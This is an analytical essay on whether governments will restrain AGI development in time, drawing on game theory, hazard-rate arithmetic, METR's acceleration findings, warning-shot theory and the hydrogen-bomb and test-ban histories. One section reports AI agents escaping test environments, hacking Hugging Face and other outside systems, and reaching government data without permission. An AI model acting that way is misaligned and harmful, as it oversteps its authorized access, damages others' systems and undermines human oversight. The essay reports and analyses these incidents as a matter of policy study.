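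The Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if the lead lasts, safety rules cause serious delay, and reaching AGI first adds more security than haste removes. Abiri rejects all three claims. On delay, Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help companies innovate by reducing uncertainty. This reasonably defends testing and disclosure, but it doesn't support pacing, which is meant to cause delay. On security, Abiri argues that hasty development would help adversaries spread disinformation and build biological weapons, and could end in AGI that nobody controls.

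Abiri still expects the idea to survive these objections, because it is useful to powerful people. Companies want less oversight, and politicians like a simple story about beating China. If that is right, showing that deregulation makes a country less safe will not be enough to change its policy.

### Why governments might race against their own interest

Even leaders with no interest in pleasing companies could end up in a race that harms their own countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how. The case for racing, they write, rests on four assumptions:

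- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever alone controls it can dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- Some other country is racing or is likely to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to compare the results. Each of two countries either races or holds back, and higher numbers are better for the country concerned:

| Outcome for a country | If the case for racing is right | After their corrections |
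|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the AI companies say they face. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum correct three of these payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race because it raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war, and the value of racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate. They raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation has benefits of its own.

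With these corrections, a country should hold back if its rival does (for a payoff of 5 instead of 3) and race if its rival races (1 instead of 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Both countries would prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it is sure enough that the other will, so a race can be reasonable to predict even when it is against everyone's interest.

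If the value of racing alone rises and nothing else changes, a smaller suspicion that its rival will race is enough to make a country race. Suppose a country thinks its rival will race with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 5(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, so racing looks better once *p* is above two thirds. If AGI gets closer and the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 4.5, racing looks better once *p* is above one third. The numbers are only illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on anything but their order.

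Suspicion can also be self-reinforcing, because a country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to think that restraint is hopeless. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They also cited research that found no good evidence that China was racing. But Chinese officials who heard Trump and Bessent in September 2026 had reason to think that the United States was pursuing such a race.

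The prediction could fail if leaders become more afraid of AI itself. If they decided that a mutual race was worse than losing, because it might kill everyone, the bottom two rows of the table would swap, and a country should hold back even if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but do not rely on it. They put more weight on agreements with inspections and penalties. Inspections would give each country better evidence of what the other is doing, and penalties would make racing alone less attractive, so it would take a stronger suspicion that the other side is racing to set off a race.

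## The case that timing decides

Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down hardened opinion on both sides within two days. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said it had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Trump dismissed the warnings. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes a capital divided over whether to unleash AI as a triumph or contain it as an emergency.

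A third position holds that both pressures grow as AI becomes more capable. More people fear AI, as the first camp expects, but a lead also becomes more valuable and more money is at stake, as the second camp expects. Whether a government imposes a brake depends on which pressure grows faster and whether the government can finish acting before AGI exists, so a country could become steadily more willing to restrain AI and still act too late.

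### A hazard rate with two pressures

In its simplest form, the third position makes the yearly hazard rate of a brake proportional to the ratio of demand to resistance:

*h* = *k* × *D* / *R*

Here *D* is the strength of demand for restraint, *R* is the strength of resistance, and *k* reflects how readily the political system acts in general. If demand and resistance both double, *h* stays the same. If demand grows sixfold in a year while resistance doubles, *h* triples. Nobody has a scale for measuring demand or resistance, so the formula can't produce a forecast. It does explain why a forecaster can conclude little from rising alarm without also knowing what happened to *R*.

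Suppose AGI is three years away. Someone who expects brakes to become likelier might put the chance of one each year, if none has happened yet, at 5, 15 and 40 percent. The chance of no brake in any of the three years is then 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60, or 0.4845, which leaves about a 51.6 percent chance of a brake. Someone who expects brakes to weaken might use the same rates in reverse. The order of the factors doesn't affect the product, so the total is the same. Two people can therefore expect opposite trends and still give the same odds of a brake before AGI.

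They differ over when it comes. With rising hazards, the chance that the brake arrives in the last year is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.40, or 32 percent. With falling hazards it is 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.05, or 2.6 percent. This matters as soon as the date of AGI moves:

| Chance of a brake before AGI | Hazards rise (5%, 15%, 40%) | Hazards fall (40%, 15%, 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI after three years | 51.6% | 51.6% |
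| AGI a year early | 19% | 49% |
| AGI a year late, at the third year's hazard | 71% | 54% |
| Third stage lasts three months instead of twelve | 29% | 50% |

If AGI comes a year early, the person who expected late brakes loses the year in which they thought brakes were most likely, and their odds of getting brakes drop from about one in two to one in five. The other person's odds barely change. So someone who expects late brakes has to lower their odds much more if progress is fast, and can raise them more if it is slow.

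The second and third rows assume that the hazard depends on the date. It could instead depend on AI capability, in which case a faster AI industry would still pass through the alarming final stage, but more quickly. If all three stages took half as long at the same yearly rates, the total would fall to 30 percent in either order, so the change would affect both views equally. But recursive self-improvement would probably shorten the last stage most, because AI does the largest share of the research then. The bottom row of the table shows that the total would again fall far more for someone who expected late brakes.

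Faster progress could also frighten people into acting. Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down was that progress had accelerated. But the extra fear would have to be large to make up for the lost time. If the final stage shrank from a year to six months, the yearly chance of a brake would have to rise from 40 to 64 percent to keep the chance during that stage at 40 percent.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up

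The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models without payment from their developers. Over eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's researchers as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

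METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The researchers found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or chips, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

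The figure of two is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 and a comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. The estimate also rests on tasks that a computer can grade, so messier work may have sped up less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

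Signs of acceleration extend beyond one company. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves to past data on four measures of capability and checks which curve best predicts results not used in the fitting. Three of the four give strong evidence of acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the work researchers get through. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the algorithms use that compute. If compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally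 and the supply of computing for experiments hasn't changed, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must get through about four to nine times as much work.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the true figure today may be around ten, because the easy ideas get used up first. Anthropic's staff informally put it at twelve. Cotra adds that the effect could compound, because each better model speeds up work on the next. A naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year.

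If that extrapolation were right, only the first year of the three-year example would count, and the chance of a brake would be 5 percent with rising hazards and 40 percent with falling ones. The extrapolation is a simple projection from one company's figures, and a bottleneck that METR did not find could still appear. But specialists' recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that forecasts for software engineering made only a month before already felt "much too conservative". A forecaster who relies on a brake in the last year before AGI should therefore take seriously the chance that this year will come sooner than expected.

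### How long a law takes

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is about this mismatch in speed. He compares American political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. He notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code, but by June 2026 they were doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He expected that one or two more years of the same trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take longer than that to pass a single law.

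The autumn of 2026 is a small example. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Twelve weeks later, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals on frontier AI. Congress had passed none of them, and only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, had backers in both parties. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models would have made about as much progress in those twelve weeks as they used to make in nearly six months.

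Even after the SAFE AI Act draft passed, most of it would take 18 months to start. If AI progress continues at twice its 2024 and 2025 pace, those 18 months would bring as much progress as 36 months at the earlier pace. The equivalent is about 20 months with METR's lowest estimate of the speedup (1.1), 25 with the estimate that includes other labs (1.4), and 52 with the highest (2.9). These figures assume a constant pace from now on, so they are too low if AI keeps speeding up its own development.

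A delay like this affects the hazard calculation in the same way as AGI arriving early. If a law needs 18 months to take effect, it must pass at least 18 months before AGI to apply in time. In the three-year example, the chance of that is 12 percent with rising hazards and 45 percent with falling ones. Someone who expects late brakes may be right that Congress will act, but the law could still take effect after AGI arrives.

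Elections add a delay that AI progress can't shorten. Basu thinks federal consensus on regulation is unlikely until early 2029 whichever party controls Congress, since Trump could veto any bill. Alarm could grow every month until then without changing who holds the veto. If Congress passed something like the SAFE AI Act in early 2029, most of it would apply from mid-2030. Part of the hazard therefore depends on the date, as in the example where AGI comes a year early.

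Amodei is more hopeful about Congress than the comparison with Treebeard suggests. He ends the June essay by claiming that a "window of opportunity" has opened, because clear evidence of risk, early economic disruption and a public backlash have come together, and that policymakers could then act much faster than usual. In the formula, this is a temporary rise in *k*, the system's readiness to act, on top of the growth in demand. The three bills of late 2026 give this some support, since their sponsors had turned vague statements into detailed text within a few months, but they don't yet show that Congress can pass such bills quickly.

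### The argument for waiting

Dean Ball, the lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan and now an analyst at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, has made the best-known case against passing strong rules early to avoid the risks of late action. Yet in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent.

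His objection is that early rules last. Once a regulator exists, companies build their products around its requirements, and the groups that benefit will defend it. Ball calls this path dependency, and he thinks a law written too soon could go wrong in three ways:

- It could address the wrong problem, for example by concentrating on AI that escapes control when the greater danger is that a few companies gain too much power.
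- It could use the wrong tool. Ball expects thresholds based on training compute to age badly and would rather regulate companies according to their spending on research and development.
- It could create the wrong institution, such as a central regulator that professions capture to protect their jobs from AI.

Open-source models show why Ball finds the choice so hard. If anyone can obtain a powerful model, AI companies have less power over everyone else, and a rule that makes open release impractical would remove that check. But he also admits that open models may turn out to be a terrible idea. He doesn't think anyone knows enough to decide, and a government that imposes its guess on millions of people needs more confidence than an investor who privately bets on the same guess.

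Ball also argues on democratic grounds that government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the state responding after people form a demand. On this view, slow legislation is partly a sign that voters have not yet decided what they want. Speaker Johnson made a similar point in September 2026. According to Basu, Johnson was willing to bring the House back to vote on AI regulation once someone had a solution, but he did not want members to rush into rules they did not yet understand.

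Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. Amodei writes that when the company set fixed lists of safety requirements for future models, requirements that mattered little could take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the lists. Congress would find it much harder to rewrite a statute than a company would to rewrite its own policy.

The argument for waiting concerns the value of a brake more than its probability. Suppose a law passed in the first year of the three-year example has a 30 percent chance of addressing the real danger, rising to 50 percent for a law passed in the second year and 80 percent in the third. Suppose also that a bad law blocks a better one. The chance of a brake that works is then 34 percent with rising hazards and 19 percent with falling hazards, because falling hazards put most of the laws in the first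 year, when legislators know least. So a country that acts late does better, provided it has the full three years. If AGI comes a year early, the chance drops to 9 percent with rising hazards and 16.5 percent with falling hazards, so the country that acted early does better despite its worse laws.

Whether Ball is right therefore depends largely on how much time governments have, and he believes they have more than many AI researchers think. He argues that even superintelligent AI would take decades to spread through the physical economy, because factories replace equipment slowly and infrastructure takes years to build. If the main dangers come from wide use, this slow spread gives legislators time to watch them develop and respond. It offers little protection against what a model does inside a data centre or over the internet. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example,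 needed no new physical infrastructure.

Ball's record suggests he is waiting for evidence and would not wait indefinitely. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025, after the abilities of reasoning models impressed him. He also accepts early action against well-defined threats, such as quantum computers that could break encryption, and early rules that would help in almost any future, such as disclosure requirements and whistleblower protections. The interview took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

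People who want strict rules also worry about path dependency. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that it was weaker than an existing proposal in Congress and could use up the demand for regulation before anything stronger passed. Ball's fear is instead that a strong first law will be mistaken. Both think the first law matters a great deal because they expect a long wait for the second.

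Amodei, who once largely agreed with Ball, offers a way to reduce this problem. The June essay cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic's answer in 2025 was disclosure laws, which impose few requirements that might prove mistaken and produce information that helps legislators write a narrower law later. The essay also describes early measures meant to speed up a later reaction. If a legislature has already created an agency, hired its inspectors and defined its powers, it can wait for clearer evidence before deciding whether to slow AI, and won't then need years to prepare.

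### Emergency powers

Governments can sometimes act without a new law. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 required no vote in Congress, and such orders can take effect within days. The emergency halting powers in the SAFE AI Act draft would also be available almost at once. The administration can set short deadlines too. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's task force on superintelligence, SI Force, had by December 4 given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

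The best reply to the claim that late action must be too late is that executive action can take effect quickly. With no delay between decision and effect, the chance of a timely brake in the three-year example returns to 51.6 percent, up from 45 percent if hazards are falling and from only 12 percent if they are rising. Those who expect restraint at the last moment are therefore relying mostly on executive power, at least in the United States, where ordinary legislation would probably come too late.

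But emergency powers depend on very few people. A president who can stop a model in days can also choose not to, or lift the order a few weeks later, and in September 2026 the president was dismissing the warnings. *R* in the formula then depends less on the balance of opinion in Congress than on one person's view of the race with China. Sudden change in either direction becomes more likely, and a smooth trend in public alarm becomes a worse guide to what will happen.

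Officials can also write an order for a product more easily than for a process. They can name a model and forbid its release. To slow recursive self-improvement, they would have to know which systems a company uses in its own research, how much those systems contribute and whether the company has stopped using them. Without inspectors and reporting rules already in place, they would have to rely largely on the company for this information.

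The company may be slow to recognize the danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration. The review appeared on November 5, almost four months after July 15. At double the earlier pace, that delay amounts to over seven months of progress before an outside body could publicly say that the threshold might already have been crossed.

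## Whether incidents lead to binding restraint

An accident could shorten these delays, because officials who have put off a problem for years may deal with it in weeks once voters are angry. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. People who expect restraint to come late often assume such an event will trigger it, so it matters whether these events lead to binding brakes, voluntary promises or little change.

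### How political scientists expect incidents to work

Thomas Birkland's article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) describes focusing events as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come. Officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time, so an industry has little chance to keep the subject quiet. Groups that had been losing the argument can then use a widely known example to recruit supporters and demand hearings.

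How much policy changes after an incident depends partly on whether groups have organized around the issue. Birkland found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance new policy, partly because scientists and engineers had organized around earthquake safety.

Getting an issue onto the agenda is still far from passing a law. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how subjects come up for decision in the US government, explains the gap with three largely separate "streams". In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. In the third, elections, changes of personnel and the public mood make a government more or less willing to act. When the three come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly. It can close because nobody had a workable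 proposal ready, because the event drops out of the news, or because people believe they have already dealt with the problem.

On Kingdon's account, a run of incidents may achieve little more than a single one. Suppose an incident always gets attention, but there is a 50 percent chance that a good bill is ready and a 20 percent chance that the government is willing to pass it. The chance of a law is then 10 percent. If five such incidents were independent, the chance of at least one law would be about 41 percent. But they are not independent if the same president would veto the bill each time. If the government is either willing every time or unwilling every time, five incidents can't raise the chance above 20 percent.

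### The dispute over AI warning shots

There are good reasons to expect AI incidents that fall short of catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AI abilities are uneven, so a system may fail alarmingly before any system can cause a decisive disaster. Slow or stalled progress would also leave more time for such failures.

The writer Gwern, discussing Sydney, the Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023, argues that a "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw about an event, not something they observe. An AI that tries to manipulate people and fails looks incompetent, or even funny, and its developer can treat the episode as a bug and patch it. Because nobody was hurt, one person concludes that it was a narrow escape and another that the danger was exaggerated. A promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot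 is therefore a weak commitment, because the people who make it also decide whether an event was one.

Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore argues that it is callous and mistaken for fellow campaigners to hope that a small disaster will bring about the restraint they want. In Elmore's example, an AI that controls hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients to minimize costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power failure and another a bad firmware update, while lawyers look for whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

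ChatGPT was Elmore's own warning shot. It hurt nobody, but Elmore already knew enough linguistics and computer science to see what it implied about the pace of AI, and soon left a job in another field to campaign. Elmore concludes that advocates have to explain the danger before an incident, since people who don't understand what the incident means will be shocked and then forget it. This fits Birkland's finding about organized groups, though Elmore wants the wider public to be ready too. That may be hard to achieve, since *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* doubts that people can still hear a warning as they once did, now that political groups get their information from separate feeds.

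Some advocates of an immediate halt have tried to work out in advance which incidents could succeed. In their scheme, the event has to come early enough to matter, make a strong and sudden impression, and surprise people who were not already worried. The public also has to blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development, not more. Finally, someone must have a suitable policy ready. Their verdicts on five possible incidents are roughly these:

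| Possible incident | What would help | What would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that AI helped to cause | It would be shocking, sudden and unexpected | Investigators might never trace it to AI, and people would want AI's help in fighting it |
| AI in military command | Commanders see its power at first hand | Much of it is secret, it has arrived gradually, and armed forces want more of it |
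| Armed robots used against civilians | The footage would be shocking | Earlier steps caused little lasting outrage, and people might blame only the police or the manufacturer |
| AI-written software that makes drones far more effective | It could alarm security officials | Governments would probably respond by investing more |
| A cyberattack on critical infrastructure | People notice when fuel or power runs out, and AI's part may be fairly easy to trace | People already expect such attacks, and may turn to AI for defence |

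In most of these cases, the hardest condition to meet is that people turn against AI development. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 percent. People who see robots destroyed instead of soldiers killed will probably want their own army to have robots.

The cyberattack row shows how little public attention depends on technical seriousness. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline's billing systems led the company to stop supplying fuel to the southeastern United States. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity companies was more sophisticated and cut off power to about 230,000 people. But the outage lasted only a few hours, and the attack drew little attention outside the security profession.

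The scheme's supporters conclude that there may well never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. Their verdicts are informed guesses, and they have a reason to discourage waiting because they want a halt now. The list of conditions is still useful because it distinguishes incidents that frighten people from incidents that would turn them against building more powerful AI.

Even an unmistakable disaster could lead governments to address the wrong problem. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so the AI behind a disaster that people survive would almost certainly be much weaker. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could reply that the real danger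 had always been misuse, and that they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer two comparisons. Researchers still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. That possibility alone might have justified a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, especially as few scientists do it, but no worldwide ban followed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough people in government had prepared for it. In Kingdon's terms, a waiting proposal and a willing government can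 matter more than what the event proves.

Leaders might also act without a disaster. With earlier dangers, politicians could often safely wait until other people had been hurt, but an AI catastrophe could kill the politicians too. If they believed this, they might respond as they would to the threat of a major war. But without a disaster, only arguments and small incidents could convince them, and Gwern expects people to explain small incidents away.

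### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside targets. The attack did little damage, but the response to it was the first evidence of what the world would do if an AI acted on its own against other people's systems, which people had argued about for years.

Other incidents came to light around the same time. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its environment during a test. In late September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education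 Department website.

These incidents met some of the conditions for an effective warning shot. Companies identified their own models as the cause, so there was little of the confusion Elmore describes, and governments still had time to respond. But the attacks did not disrupt anything most people use every day. Repetition may also have made them less surprising. On September 10, *Infosecurity Magazine* headlined a report "Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident".

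Company leaders reacted most strongly. OpenAI paused some of its frontier work, and Amodei's September 12 call to slow down won the support of three rival company heads within hours. Elmore would expect this, since people who had thought about misaligned AI for years understood the significance of a fairly harmless example.

Amodei also cited faster AI progress and had already called for stricter regulation in June, so the incident was not the only cause. It probably strengthened a change of mind already under way and gave executives a concrete example to cite when explaining it.

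The incident increased demand for action in Congress but did not change who could block it. By September 10 senators from both parties were preparing an AI safety bill, and Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence followed later that month. But on September 13 Speaker Johnson came out against an emergency moratorium, and Trump dismissed the warnings. Many people now saw a problem, which met one of Kingdon's conditions. But the proposals were still unfinished, and Johnson, who controlled the House schedule, and Trump, who held the veto, were unwilling to go as far as a moratorium.

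### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's main response came on September 29, when Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use it that day, so the title does not imply that the Accord is about AI far more capable than people.

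Mascellino lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
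3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of this is legally enforceable. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety while continuing to support rapid data centre construction.

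The promise about hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. But none of the four layers delays a release, limits training or slows the use of AI in AI research, so a company could keep every promise and still develop AI as fast as before. Amodei had called for slower development 17 days earlier, but the Accord adopted little from his proposals beyond outside evaluation. The Accord is also weaker than Illinois's SB 315, which legally requires a yearly outside audit.

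This is a mild version of the wrong remedy that Yudkowsky and Soares feared. The agents' behaviour worried Amodei because of what stronger systems might do, but most of the Accord's requests to companies are about managing their current models better.

On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives would find it harder to ignore such warnings if an independent board committee also received them, but the Accord sets no penalty for a company whose committee does nothing.

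The Accord could make a binding law either less or more likely. Kingdon's windows can close when people think they have dealt with a problem, and David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu describes this as treating the matter as mission accomplished. Amodei also signed the Accord but told reporters that it was only "a start", and its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

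Events that autumn gave Amodei's reading some support. Members of Congress kept working on their frontier AI proposals, and SI Force had a December 31 deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, a measure much like the Accord's third layer. A government does more by setting deadlines than by only collecting signatures, but deadlines alone don't slow anyone down.

### How much a single case can tell

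The Hugging Face incident helped put slowing AI on the national agenda within weeks, but it had led to no federal statute by early December. A few months is too short to judge whether Congress will act. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in March 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act. The same interval after the Hugging Face incident would end around the turn of 2028. A response at that ordinary pace could come too late if AI develops as fast as Amodei expects.

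The small amount of damage also means that the case barely tests the claim that a disaster with many victims would bring a halt. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that incidents readily lead to laws and that they rarely do. The chance of a federal statute within a few months of such a mild incident might be 10 percent if incidents readily lead to laws and 2 percent if they rarely do. When no statute appears, the reader's confidence that incidents readily lead to laws should fall only from 50 to 48 percent. If the incident had killed thousands of people, and the corresponding chances were 70 and 20 percent, the lack of a statute would cut that confidence to 27 percent.

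That summer, officials used binding export controls when they feared what hackers could do with Anthropic's models, but the White House responded with a voluntary agreement after OpenAI's agents attacked other people's systems.

One explanation is that officials may see a model that helps hackers as a weapon, but an agent that escapes from a test as a company's mistake, which the company can correct. If so, binding brakes are more likely to follow evidence of dangerous misuse than evidence that AI is escaping human control. But misuse was also easier to respond to, because the government already had export controls and could apply them to particular models for a few weeks. It had no comparable tool for slowing the development of AI agents across the industry, and slowing it would have meant accepting the delay that Trump and Johnson said would help China.

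## What earlier dangerous technologies show

The Hugging Face incident is only months old, but historians have had decades to study earlier scares. Five are worth comparing with AI because each time, people tried to restrain a technology they thought could cause a catastrophe. The choice officials faced in 1949 over the hydrogen bomb also resembled today's, because the weapon did not yet exist and they believed a rival could build it too.

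### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In September 1949 an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactivity from the first Soviet atomic test. The test came about two years earlier than intelligence sources had predicted, according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Some officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an ordinary atomic bomb to set off a far larger fusion explosion.

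The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee led by Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. The committee gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs, and its size would be limited only by what a plane or ship could carry. None of the eight members present supported a high-priority programme. Six thought the United States should never build the bomb, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the country to invite others to join a pledge against such weapons.

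The advisers also addressed fears of a Soviet lead. The majority argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could already retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test, so a pledge could work without inspectors. In the same report, the committee called for more work on battlefield atomic weapons and for studies of how to produce more nuclear material, so it did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

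The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) was divided over the hydrogen bomb when it wrote to President Truman on November 9. Three of its five members opposed building the bomb at that time. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control and go ahead if that failed. All five agreed that development would probably take at least three years and that Soviet scientists could probably work about as fast. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

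Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought waiting was too dangerous. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told Truman that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not.

The Soviet test did much to defeat the advisers. John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary and an opponent of the Super, claimed that military leaders had seen no need for the weapon before Truman announced the test on September 23. But Truman also presented the test in his announcement as a reason for enforceable international control of atomic energy, and Smyth thought it called for new negotiations.

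Publicity also hurt the advisers' case. Another senator mentioned the Super on television in November, and by mid-January it was front-page news. On January 31, 1950, Truman told the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, that the excitement had left him no choice but to go ahead. This was probably not the whole reason, since a historical account on Oxford University Press's blog says Truman had made up his mind before the meeting, which lasted seven minutes.

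In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) promised to continue the work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. But according to The New York Review of Books, neither government held back or ever raised the question with the other, so the secret approach that Dean and Strauss had wanted never happened.

The United States had already committed itself to developing a thermonuclear bomb when Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* reported in August 1950 that it was still impossible to say whether one was feasible. American scientists tested their first thermonuclear device in November 1952, and Soviet scientists tested a comparable design three years later. The Soviet Union had begun its own high-priority programme at about the same time as the United States, so American restraint alone would probably not have prevented the race. It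 is unknown whether a mutual pledge could have prevented it, because nobody proposed one to Moscow.

### The missile crisis and the test ban, 1962–63

The two countries had more success in limiting nuclear tests, though their first attempt failed. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes a pause without a treaty that began in late 1958 and lasted nearly three years while negotiators argued about inspections. The Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing in September 1961. Lawmakers and the military pressed President Kennedy to respond, and the United States resumed underground testing that month. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

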